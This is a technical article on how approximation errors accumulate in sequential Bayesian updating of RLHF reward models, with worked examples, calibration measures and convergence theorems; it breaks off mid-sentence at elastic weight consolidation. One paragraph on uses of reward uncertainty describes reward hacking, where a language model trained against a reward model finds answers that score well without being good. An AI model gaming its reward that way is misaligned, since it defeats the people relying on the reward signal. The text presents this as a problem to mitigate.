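# Accumulated approximation error in sequential Bayesian updating of reward models

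## Reward models, posteriors and repeated Bayesian updating

A reward model scores how good an output is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for large language models, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers with high scores. An ordinary reward model gives only one score per output, while a Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and so also measures how firmly the data support each score.

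Preference data often arrive in batches over months of use. A Bayesian model can update its current distribution with each batch, without revisiting the earlier comparisons. This is called sequential updating. For neural networks, nobody can compute the update exactly, so each update stores an approximation, and the next update starts from there. The accumulated error is the gap, after many updates, between the stored distribution and the exact distribution given all the data.

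### Learning a reward from comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. Nobody observes a reward, only this choice, which carries at most one bit of information.

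The link from choices to rewards is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′ with rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y′), it sets

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the dataset. In practice, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that returns a single number. If they train only a linear head and freeze the rest, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, each with 4,096 entries for a model such as LLaMA 7B.

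The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never fix the absolute level. Two copies of a reward model can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison and still give very different scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a term to the training loss that pulls rewards toward zero, because otherwise this offset can inflate the apparent disagreement between copies and thus the estimated uncertainty.

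### A distribution in place of a single answer

Ordinary training produces a single set of parameters θ, even when it has few comparisons to learn from. Bayesian training starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over plausible parameters before any data, and updates it on the data seen so far to get a posterior. Each θ in the posterior defines a reward function, which predicts the preference for each pair. When these predictions disagree, there is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Human judgements are also noisy. The Bradley-Terry model treats each choice as the toss of a biased coin, so this noise would remain even if the true θ were known.

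The two add up. Let Y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise, and let P(θ) be the chance of a win under parameters θ. Then

variance of Y = variance of P(θ) across the posterior + average of P(θ)(1 − P(θ)).

Suppose half the posterior weight is on parameters that give the first answer a 0.9 chance and half is on parameters that give it 0.1. The average forecast is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is noise. For another pair, every plausible θ might give 0.5. The forecast and total variance are the same, but all of the variance is now noise, and more data will not reduce it.

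What counts as noise depends on the model. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that the reward is a fixed function and that all randomness enters at the moment of choice. Some other groups let the reward be noisy too, which flattens the Bradley-Terry curve toward 0.5. A standard reward model treats disagreement between people with different tastes as noise, although Liu and colleagues regard that variation as information.

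### Updating one batch at a time

Write D₁, D₂, … for successive batches of comparisons. If the choices are independent once θ is fixed, Bayes' rule makes the posterior after t batches proportional to the prior times every batch's likelihood:

p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ p(θ) · p(D₁ | θ) · … · p(Dₜ | θ).

Everything on the right except the last factor is, up to a constant, the posterior after t − 1 batches. So

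p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) · p(Dₜ | θ).

In sequential Bayesian updating, the posterior after one update becomes the prior for the next. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) bases its method for training networks on a stream of tasks on this recursion. The recursion also holds when the system picks its own comparisons, provided the selection rule depends only on earlier data, because such a rule adds no factor involving θ to the likelihood.

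A case with one unknown shows what exact updating buys. Let q be the chance that people prefer system A's answers to system B's, with every value of q equally likely at the start. In the first batch A wins 7 comparisons out of 10, and the posterior is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose two numbers are the wins and losses, each plus one. In the second batch A wins 2 out of 10, and the posterior becomes Beta(10, 12). Taking the batches in the opposite order gives Beta(3, 9) and then, again, Beta(10, 12). Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, treats this indifference to order as a mark of true Bayesian inference and sequential learning as a test of how well an approximation preserves it. Once the two numbers are in hand, the twenty comparisons can go in the bin. (The indifference is only welcome while tastes hold still. If A's slide from 7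 wins to 2 reflects a change in what people want, exact updating of this model will average over the change.)

The remaining guarantee concerns the coverage of intervals, which is the share of cases in which a stated interval or set contains the truth. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact posterior intervals have their stated coverage on average over true parameters drawn from the prior. The guarantee does not extend to any single parameter value, a limit that *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also stresses.

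That gap is easy to calculate in the simplest model that Cai and colleagues use, where θ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is observed once with noise of the same standard deviation. The 95% interval contains the true θ 99.4% of the time if θ is 0, but only 78% of the time if θ is 2. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. A deployed reward model serves one population of users, which is closer to a single θ than to a draw from many, so even perfect computation guarantees less than the word "calibrated" suggests. All of this also assumes that the prior and the Bradley-Terry likelihood are correct.

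### Why neural networks force an approximation

The Beta example works because each posterior is another Beta distribution, which two numbers describe. For a neural reward model, however, the product of a Gaussian prior and Bradley-Terry likelihoods is not Gaussian, and normalising it requires integrating over all the parameters at once.

Even a Gaussian approximation becomes very large for big networks, because its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network of seven billion parameters needs a matrix of about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) lets the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. After every comparison, it updates the matrix with an extended Kalman filter, a method from signal processing that replaces a curved function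 with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate. The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the paper leaves open whether the approach works for reward models the size of large language models.

Their timings show why people accept approximate sequential updates. With 60 comparisons per task, the filter ran roughly five times faster than an ensemble, mainly because it used only the newest comparison, while the ensemble was retrained on all the comparisons collected so far.

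Three families of approximation dominate work on reward models:

- A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the most probable parameters, with its width set by the curvature there; Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply one to the last layer of a language-model reward model, about 512 parameters.
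- A variational approximation is the member of some simple family that lies closest to the target, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another; *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) fits a Beta distribution over the preference probability in this way.
- An ensemble is a handful of reward models trained separately, often from different random starting points, whose spread stands in for the width of the posterior.

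In sequential updating, the approximate posterior (a simpler distribution used in place of the exact one) becomes the prior for the next batch. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that errors may accumulate as the approximation is repeated.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among pairs for which a reward model gives the first answer a 0.7 chance of winning, the first answer should win about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the absolute gap between each bin's average forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

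Suppose that in five of ten comparisons, the model gives the first answer a 0.9 chance of winning, and the first answer wins four. In the other five, the model gives it a 0.6 chance, and it wins three. The gaps between forecast and win rate are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is their average, 0.05. The Brier score is 0.205. The table compares these results with two alternatives on the same data. It counts each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, because a forecast of 0.9 for one answer is also a forecast of 0.1 for the other.

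| Forecasts for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

The reward model in the last row has a perfect ECE but is useless, because it gives every answer the same score. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that binned measures can give a good score to a predictor that ignores its input, and that the Brier score is usually above zero even under perfect calibration, as the middle row shows. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, adds that the ECE depends on the choice of bins, since few bins hide errors and many bins leave too few cases in each. An ECE quoted alone is therefore weak evidence, and Zhou and Biyik report both measures. The two measures ranked their methods differently on the one task they tested for calibration, where their filter had the lowest ECE of five methods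 and an ensemble that chose its own comparisons had the lowest Brier score.

### Calibrated forecasts and calibrated uncertainty

Both measures assess the preference probability but not the epistemic uncertainty behind it, so a model can score well even when its estimate of that uncertainty is badly wrong.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, illustrate the difference between noise and epistemic uncertainty with pictures that viewers may see as a vase or as two faces. In one set, every picture is ambiguous and people split evenly on each. The other set mixes clear vases with clear faces that the classifier has not yet learned to tell apart. A forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on both sets, but the correct epistemic variance is 0 for the ambiguous set and 0.25 for the mixed one. Ciosek and colleagues call a predictor second-order calibrated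 if, among the inputs that share a stated mean and variance, the true probabilities have that mean and variance. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, had shown that a closely related condition makes the noise estimate correct on average over the inputs that receive the same prediction.

Checking whether a model's epistemic uncertainty is right requires two independent labels for the same input. Two people labelling the same picture agree half the time in the ambiguous set and always in the mixed set, but with only one label per picture the two sets look identical. Preference data for language models typically hold a single comparison per prompt, so the standard datasets cannot be used to check a reward model's epistemic uncertainty.

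*RewardUQ* offers a partial substitute. It converts each reward interval into upper and lower limits on the preference probability, then measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside those limits. For the two model sizes it examined closely, this error stayed below 0.01, while the ECE was below 0.1. The test detects intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, since limits of 0 and 1 would always give an error of zero.

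Uncertainty about the reward itself is even harder to check. Reward leads of 5 and 8 units correspond to win probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, which an evaluation on a few thousand comparisons could barely separate. A forecast can therefore be well calibrated even when the reward is off by three units.

### What the uncertainty is for

Its most common use is to choose which comparisons to ask people for. Zhou and Biyik pick the pair with the largest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The gain is about 0.53 bits for the pair above with forecasts split between 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for the pair where every θ gives 0.5. Of the three selection rules they tried, only this one matched or beat random choice for all five methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses uncertainty estimates to guide preference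 data collection, with upper confidence limits on the probability that one response beats another.

Reward uncertainty can also be used to limit reward hacking, in which a language model trained hard against a reward model tends to find answers that score well without being good. One remedy is to mark down answers whose reward is uncertain. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive that, for a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², training should use μ − σ²/(2β) as the reward, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. With β = 0.1 and σ² = 0.2, the markdown is one unit of reward. If the stated standard deviation is half the correct value, the markdown falls to a quarter of a unit.

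The system can also send uncertain cases to a person instead of relying on its own score. Hahami and colleagues cite a version that sends them to a stronger language model, which is faster and cheaper than a human judge.

These uses depend on different properties of the posterior. Choosing comparisons depends mostly on the ranking of uncertainties, so it would still work if the posterior were too narrow everywhere by about the same factor. The markdown and the decision to defer depend on the absolute size of the uncertainty. A reward model whose variance has shrunk too far will still select sensible comparisons, but it will penalise too little and defer too few cases.

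## How the error of one update enters the next

Sequential updating with an approximation repeats two operations. The system multiplies the stored distribution by the likelihood of the new batch, as Bayes' rule requires, and then replaces the product with a distribution simple enough to store. Nguyen and colleagues write the pair as

qₜ = proj(qₜ₋₁ · p(Dₜ | θ)),

where q₀ is the prior. The symbol "proj" stands for a projection, meaning any rule that takes the product and returns a member of the chosen family.

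Four approximation rules each give a known algorithm when repeated at every update. Laplace's approximation gives Laplace propagation. Minimising KL divergence gives online variational inference, also known as streaming variational Bayes. Moment matching, which chooses the family member with the same means and variances as the product of the previous approximation and the new likelihood, gives assumed density filtering. Importance sampling, which keeps a weighted set of sample points, gives sequential Monte Carlo. An ensemble stores no density, so the formulas below fit it only loosely.

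If the exact posterior belongs to the approximating family after every batch, the variational rule returns it exactly. The classic case is the Kalman filter, which tracks a Gaussian quantity through linear measurements. *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning* (2025) proves in a very general setting that exact sequential updating agrees with a single fit to all the data. So if the final answer depends on how the data was divided into batches, the cause is either the projection or the numerical optimiser that carries it out.

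### The step errors add up

Let rₜ be the normalised product before the projection:

rₜ(θ) = qₜ₋₁(θ) · p(Dₜ | θ) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the constant that makes it integrate to one. The step error is the error that one update adds when qₜ replaces rₜ. On the log scale it is a function of the parameters,

eₜ(θ) = log qₜ(θ) − log rₜ(θ),

positive where the projection gives θ too much density and negative where it gives too little. Combining the two lines gives

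log qₜ(θ) = log qₜ₋₁(θ) + log p(Dₜ | θ) + eₜ(θ) − log Zₜ.

Now apply this to every batch from the first to the T-th. The result contains the log prior, all T log-likelihoods, all T step errors and some constants. The log of the exact posterior contains the same log prior and the same log-likelihoods, plus a constant of its own. Subtracting one from the other leaves

log q_T(θ) − log p(θ | D₁, …, D_T) = e₁(θ) + e₂(θ) + … + e_T(θ) + constant.

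The left side is the accumulated error on the log scale. The identity needs no assumption about the family or about the size of the errors, and each step error enters with a weight of one, however old it is. (The terms do influence one another, since each eₜ depends on the qₜ₋₁ from which the update started.)

An error in the odds between hypotheses carries over in full because the next update multiplies the exact and the approximate distribution by the same likelihood. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and the exact posterior gives the second a probability of 1% while the approximate posterior gives it 0.1%. Hardly any forecast would reveal the difference. Then a batch arrives that is 100 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. The exact probability rises to 50%, and the approximate one to 9%. The two sets of odds still differ by a factor of about ten, but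 the gap in probability has grown from 0.9 percentage points to 41.

The step errors cancel or reinforce one another depending on their signs at each θ. Sampling noise in a Monte Carlo projection differs from update to update, and a sum of T independent errors with mean zero typically grows like √T. A projection that discards the same feature of the posterior each time produces errors of the same shape and sign, so their sum grows like T. The information in the data also grows like T, so random errors shrink relative to it while systematic errors stay in roughly constant proportion.

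### Two features that usually occur together

A model with two parameters shows the systematic case in full. Suppose the reward depends on the length of an answer and on its level of detail, with unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂. Long answers are usually detailed too, so people's judgements reveal the sum of the weights well and the difference between them badly. To keep the arithmetic exact, let people give numerical scores with Gaussian noise instead of choices. The prior is N(0, I), which means that the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each batch adds the information matrix

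[[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Information here means precision, the inverse of variance. Each batch adds 1.9 units along (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both weights rise together, but only 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2, the contrast that distinguishes caring about length from caring about detail. Exact updating adds these contributions to the prior precision of 1, so the variance of the contrast after t batches is 1/(1 + 0.1t).

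Now suppose the projection is mean-field, so it treats all parameters as independent. The mean-field Gaussian closest in KL divergence to a Gaussian target keeps the target's mean and the diagonal of its precision matrix, and drops the off-diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry starts at 1 and grows by 1 per batch, so after t updates the stored precision is 1 + t for both weights. Because the off-diagonal entries are gone, the precision is the same in every direction, and the stated variance of the contrast is 1/(1 + t). After ten batches that is 0.09, while the correct value is 0.5.

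The error also affects the mean. At update t, the system combines a stored precision of t with 0.1 units of new information, so along the contrast the estimate moves only 0.1/(t + 0.1) of the way toward the new batch's estimate. Exact updating would move it 0.1/(1 + 0.1t) of the way. At the hundredth update, the system moves the estimate 0.1% of the way, compared with 0.9% under exact updating.

To see how far off the estimate ends up, let Vₜ be its expected squared error along the contrast, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior. One batch on its own would estimate the contrast with variance 1/0.1 = 10. Combining the old error and the new noise with the weights just given yields

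Vₜ = (t² · Vₜ₋₁ + 0.1) / (t + 0.1)², with V₀ = 1.

This gives V₁ = 0.909, V₁₀ = 0.663 and V₁₀₀ = 0.429. The table compares their square roots with the stated standard deviations. The last two columns are for the batch approximation, the same mean-field Gaussian fitted once to all the data.

| Updates | Stated standard deviation | Typical error | Error ÷ stated | Coverage of 95% intervals | Batch: error ÷ stated | Batch: coverage |
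|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 85% | 1.35 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 53% | 2.3 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 6.6 | 23% | 3.0 | 48% |

The batch approximation has the same stated variance but the correct mean, so its ratio is √((1 + t)/(1 + 0.1t)). This levels off near 3.2, where the 95% interval contains the truth about 46% of the time. The sequential ratio keeps growing, roughly as t^0.4 for large t. It reaches about 16 after a thousand updates, when the 95% interval contains the truth less than a tenth of the time. The sequential estimate still approaches the truth, but its typical error shrinks like t^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many batches. With exact updating, it takes four times as many once the prior has stopped mattering. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent every posterior in this example, so it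 introduces no approximation error.

The step errors show where the trouble comes from. Write u for the position along (1, 1)/√2 and v for the position along the contrast, with uₜ and vₜ the estimates after update t. Then, up to a constant,

eₜ = 0.45(u − uₜ)² − 0.45(v − vₜ)².

Along v, adding this term has the same effect as adding an observation equal to the current estimate, with a precision of 0.9. This invented observation outweighs the real data nine to one. A hundred updates add a hundred such observations, each holding the estimate close to its previous value. Sequential updating does more damage than a single batch fit because it uses the false width in later estimates, while the batch fit misstates the width only once, at the end.

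Along u the error has the opposite sign. Each update discards 0.9 units of real precision, so intervals for u are slightly too wide, with coverage of about 98%. Tests on ordinary answers, where length and detail rise together, would therefore show the model to be slightly underconfident. The failure would appear on answers that are long but empty, or short but detailed, which a language model trained against the reward could easily produce.

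Step errors can cancel when the data change. If the second batch comes from a task in which detailed answers tend to be short, its correlation could be −0.9. The off-diagonal entries of the two batches would then sum to zero, and the stored precision of 3 in every direction would be exactly right. The mean would still be shifted, in proportion to how far the estimate moved between the two updates. Mean-field errors are most harmful when every batch has the same correlations.

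A different projection does not necessarily help. Moment matching keeps the correct variance of each weight in a single projection, so fitting all ten batches at once would give 0.275 for both weights. When the projection is repeated after each of the ten batches, the variance falls to 0.11, close to the 0.09 that the KL rule gives. Each update starts from a distribution that has already lost the correlation, so the next batch looks more informative about each weight than it is. After a hundred updates, moment matching gives each weight a variance of 0.010, while the correct value is 0.048.

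### Fixed parameters: errors persist or grow

Over a long sequence of updates, step errors can persist or grow, level off, or fade. The outcome depends on whether the parameters are fixed or changing, how informative the data are in each direction of parameter space, and whether the approximating family can represent the posterior's shape.

Standard reward models treat the parameters as fixed, so each update only multiplies by a likelihood and projects. Neither step shrinks the log ratio between the exact and the approximate posterior. An old error can still come to matter less, because its effect depends on how much it varies across the region where the posterior has its mass, and that region gets smaller as data accumulate. If only the first update in the two-feature example used the mean-field projection and the other 99 kept the full covariance, the stored precision along the contrast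 would be 11.9 instead of 11, and the interval would be about 4% too narrow. A single error of this kind is like a slightly wrong prior, which enough data will overwhelm.

Errors build up when the projection repeats the same mistake with every batch, and the direction of the error also matters. Along the contrast, each update added 0.1 units of real information and 0.9 units of false precision, so more data of the same kind could not correct the ratio between them.

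Surprising data are a separate danger. Wiebe, Granade and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Bayesian Inference via Rejection Filtering*, bound the damage that an error in the prior can do in one Bayes update. If the approximate prior differs from the exact one by Δ(θ), and the new data E have an overall probability of P(E), then for small enough Δ the error in the posterior mean is at most

4 · M · Σ P(E | θ)|Δ(θ)| / P(E),

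where M is the largest size that the parameters can have. A small P(E) in the denominator can turn a negligible error into a large one, as happened in the example with two hypotheses. If the batch there had a probability of 50% under the second hypothesis and 0.5% under the first, it would occur about once in a hundred times.

The condition for stability over many updates also accounts for the re-approximation. Improbable data must be rare, and the approximate distribution must not change too sharply when its mean and covariance change a little. A reward model that has just begun to receive data from a new group of users, or on a new kind of prompt, does not meet this condition. The analysis gives orders of magnitude for bounded parameters, so it can be used to identify the risk but not to quantify it for a particular network.

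Methods for tracking changing quantities also accumulate error when used to learn fixed ones. A common approach is to add the fixed parameters to the changing state and run an approximate filter on both. Campbell, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Variational Filtering and Parameter Learning*, call such approaches "notoriously unreliable" and describe the extended Kalman filter as an ad hoc Gaussian approximation. Zhou and Biyik's reward learner uses that filter and performs well over 60 comparisons per task, but these results do not show how it would perform over thousands.

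### Changing preferences: errors level off

If the quantity of interest instead changes between updates, and the model includes this change, each cycle has a transition step before conditioning on the new data. This step predicts how the quantity may have changed. It blurs both the exact and the approximate distribution, which brings them closer together.

Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper first published in 1998, proved that for systems with finitely many states this happens at a guaranteed rate. Take any two starting states and compare the distributions of where each may lead. These distributions overlap to some extent, and the smallest overlap over all pairs is the mixing rate γ. One transition multiplies the KL divergence between any two distributions by at most 1 − γ. Conditioning on data does not increase that divergence on average,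 when the average runs over the data that the exact model predicts. If each projection adds at most ε, the expected accumulated error is therefore no more than

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ.

If a user base has two possible tastes and switches from one to the other with a probability of 5% between batches, the mixing rate γ is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the expected accumulated error is at most ten step errors. If the probability of a switch is 0.1%, the limit is 500 step errors. With no switching, the parameters are fixed, γ is zero and the limit is infinite.

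The guarantee weakens quickly as the system grows. Twenty independent tastes of this kind, treated as one large system, have a mixing rate below one in a million, because two opposite starting points can lead to the same state only if at least ten tastes switch at once from one of them. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.1 by requiring the approximate distribution to treat the twenty tastes as independent, even if the exact distribution does not. When the parts interact, the guaranteed rate falls to (γ/r)^q if each part depends on at most r others and influences at most q. With γ = 0.1 and r and q both equal to 2, the accumulated error is at most 400 step errors. Boyen and Koller also warn that splitting highly correlated variables into independent parts increases the error of each projection, which applies directly to length and detail. A designer therefore has to weigh the better contraction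 that independence gives against the larger step error.

The theorem bounds only the average error over data sequences. Boyen and Koller note that the error after a very unlikely sequence might be large, although later transitions would shrink it again. The size of ε is also hard for a developer to check, because it measures the distance to the exact posterior, which nobody has. Boyen and Koller offer a sufficient condition that is easier to check, a cap on the log ratio between the distributions before and after each projection.

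Recent work on filtering replaces the finite state space with an assumption. Li, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Ensemble Controlled-Flow Filtering for Implicit Data Assimilation*, study systems such as weather models, in which an ensemble of simulated states follows a changing system. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which lies between 0 and 1. Their assumption is that the exact filter forgets its starting point exponentially. If two copies of it start from different distributions and receive the same data, the distance between them after k steps is at most C · ρᵏ times the initial distance, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. It follows that

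accumulated error after k steps ≤ C · ρᵏ · (initial error) + C/(1 − ρ) · (largest step error).

With C = 1 and step errors of 0.01, the second term is 0.1 when ρ = 0.9. When ρ = 0.99, it is 1, a limit that every pair of distributions satisfies. Li and colleagues note that the bound becomes less informative as ρ approaches one. The assumption concerns only the exact filter, so a better approximation cannot make it true. Proving it usually requires a transition that mixes at a uniform rate and likelihoods bounded above and away from zero. A reward model with fixed parameters has no transition, and Bradley-Terry likelihoods can come arbitrarily close to zero unless the rewards are capped.

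An error that has levelled off may still be well above the filter's own estimate of it. Li and colleagues ran several filters with 20 ensemble members for 1,000 cycles on a chaotic equation with 1,024 grid points. Over the last tenth of the run, the spread of two tuned Kalman-type ensembles was about 1.1 times their actual error. One competing method had an average error smaller than the measurement noise, but its spread was only 0.04 times its error, so it understated its uncertainty by a factor of about 26.

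Another of their experiments shows how a narrow distribution can preserve a mistake. Each of 20 coordinates was in one of two wells, which the sensor could barely tell apart. By the final step, a Kalman-type ensemble had collapsed into a single well for every coordinate, and for two coordinates it was the wrong well. The ensemble had so little spread left that later measurements could hardly correct it. The invented observations in the two-feature example have much the same effect.

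For changing states, Campbell and colleagues split the total error of a variational approximation into one term per step, as in the identity for fixed parameters. Here the terms cover the state's whole history, and only one concerns its current value, so someone who needs only that value can ignore the others. The error for fixed parameters can't be separated this way because their current value is also their value at every earlier time.

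Earlier errors contract in this way when the update includes a transition that models how people's tastes change. If tastes drift but the reward model assumes they are fixed, this contraction doesn't occur, and the exact posterior used as the standard of comparison also rests on that false assumption. Forgetting factors, which reduce the weight of older data at each update, can make earlier errors fade somewhat in a model without a transition.

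### Informative data and a matching family: errors wash out

In the 1990s, physicists studying learning in simple networks found conditions under which, for fixed parameters, one pass with a Gaussian approximation does as well in the long run as a fit to all the data. Opper (1996), in *Online Versus Off-line Learning from Random Examples*, showed that an iterated Gaussian approximation reaches the same asymptotic error rate as the best batch algorithm when learning a smooth rule that the model can represent exactly. Opper and Winther, in *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning*, described the method as an update followed by a projection and showed that it is asymptotically efficient with a Gaussian family, so no other method would extract more information from a large dataset.

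In *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, Lee, Choi and Chae (2025) prove a stronger result about the whole distribution. The classical Bernstein-von Mises theorem says that with enough data, an exact posterior becomes Gaussian, with the width that ordinary statistical theory predicts. They show that the sequential approximation converges to the same Gaussian, assuming that the model is correct, the log-likelihood is concave and smooth, and the approximating Gaussian has a full covariance matrix.

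A rough calculation shows why the step errors fade. Let every batch contain n comparisons, and hold the number of parameters fixed. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of a batch is a quadratic plus a cubic correction of order n. A full Gaussian absorbs the quadratic exactly, so only the correction causes error. After t batches the posterior is about 1/√(nt) wide, and across that width the correction amounts to

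n · (nt)^(−3/2) = t^(−3/2) · n^(−1/2).

Each later update therefore adds less error. The factors t^(−3/2) sum to at most about 2.6, however long the sequence, so the total error is of order 1/√n. Lee and colleagues obtain the same rate for a single projection. The full proof must track the errors in the mean and the precision separately, and Lee and colleagues note that a rigorous analysis is already challenging for two batches.

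In the two-feature example, the mean-field family drops a term that is part of the quadratic. Relative to the information in the batch, that term is as large at the hundredth update as at the first. Larger batches help only a little. When the same data arrive in ten batches instead of a hundred, the final ratio of error to stated standard deviation falls from 6.6 to 5.5.

The worked case is logistic regression. A Bradley-Terry reward model reduces to this case when only its linear head is trainable. The total variation distance between the sequential and exact posteriors then stays below a constant times √(p³/n) at every update, where p is the largest of the number of parameters, the logarithm of the batch size, and the logarithm of the number of batches. The result covers random features whose variance is not close to zero in any direction. Features from a language model may hardly vary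 in some directions, and the effective sample size in those directions is small.

Here n is the number of comparisons in a single batch. For the head of about 512 parameters that Cercola, Capretti and Formentin used, p³ is 134 million, and for 4,096 features it is 69 billion. The theorem gives a sufficient condition with an unspecified constant, so smaller batches may well be enough, but no realistic preference dataset is nearly large enough for the proof to apply. A full covariance matrix is practical for the smaller head but not for a whole network, so a whole network fails the condition on the family regardless of the number of comparisons.

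The effect of very small batches is less settled. Lee and colleagues conjectured that their theorem fails when each update uses a single observation, and in their simulations of that case the sequential estimate was markedly less precise than the batch estimate. *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, replaces the log-likelihood of each observation with a quadratic around the current estimate, which makes the update a short formula. The quadratic is accurate only near the true parameters, so an early error can spoil later updates.

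They illustrate the danger with Newton's method, which also relies on a local quadratic. To minimise √(x² + 1), it replaces x with −x³ at every step. From 0.9 it goes to −0.73, 0.39 and −0.06, approaching the minimum at zero, but from 1.1 it diverges to −1.33, 2.36 and −13. The remedy is a warm start, in which the system refits everything in one batch for the first observations and switches to single updates only when the estimate is close enough. They prove that with this change the intervals become valid without any growth in batch size. In some of their experiments, leaving out the warm start slowed convergence substantially, but logistic regression did well without it. This is encouraging for a linear reward head with a full covariance matrix, although the theorem still assumes a correct model.

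A good posterior at the end of the sequence does not guarantee good behaviour along the way. A deployed reward model makes predictions after every update, and each uses whatever distribution is stored at the time. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, therefore adds up the extra prediction loss over the whole path. Two distances determine his bound. One is εₜ, the typical distance of the exact posterior from the true parameters, and the other is αₜ, the distance between the approximate and the exact posterior. Under a smoothness condition on the predictions, the extra loss at each round is at most a constant times

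εₜ · αₜ + αₜ².

An approximation error therefore adds less to the prediction loss when the exact posterior is narrow, provided that the error shrinks too. If the approximation error and the width of the exact posterior both shrink like 1/√t, the approximation adds about 1/t to the loss in round t, or about log T over T rounds. Exact Bayesian prediction in a regular model with finitely many parameters has a cumulative loss of the same order, so the approximation changes only the constant. One of Ohn's examples, a compressed Gaussian process, shows that the KL divergence to the exact posterior need not go to zero, as long as the displacement stays within about the width of that posterior.

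Mean-field updating of the two correlated weights fails this test. The exact posterior narrows like 1/√t, but the approximation's distance from it shrinks only like t^(−0.1), as slowly as the error of the estimate. The bound on the total extra loss then grows like T^0.8 instead of log T. On ordinary answers, the actual extra loss per batch remains tiny because the contrast contributes little to their scores. After a hundred updates, the error along the contrast adds about 0.02 to the expected log loss of a whole batch, compared with 0.005 under exact updating.

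## Laplace updates and elastic weight consolidation

A Laplace approximation centres the posterior on the trained network's weights, so carrying it from one batch to the next takes little computation beyond ordinary training and one measurement of curvature. Much of the early work applied the method to continual learning, where each batch is a new task and the network must still perform well on the old ones.

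### One update, step by step

Between batches, the system stores a mean μ and a precision matrix Λ. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the update for batch t:

1. Train on the new batch with a penalty for leaving the old mean, by minimising −log p(Dₜ | θ) + ½(θ − μₜ₋₁)ᵀΛₜ₋₁(θ − μₜ₋₁). The minimum is the new mean μₜ.
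2. Measure the curvature Hₜ, which is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(Dₜ | θ), at μₜ.
3. Add it to the stored precision, so that Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + Hₜ.

The new mean and precision define the penalty for the next batch. The penalty is strong in directions that earlier data tightly constrained and weak in the others.

The old penalty is already quadratic, so the update carries it over exactly. The step error is therefore the difference between the new batch's log-likelihood and the quadratic that replaces it. This assumes that training reaches the minimum. If the optimiser stops early, the objective still has a nonzero gradient at μₜ, which the stored Gaussian omits.

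### From Bayes' rule to the EWC loss

The full matrix Λ is far too large for most networks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from DeepMind, keeps only its diagonal. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train on task B after task A by minimising

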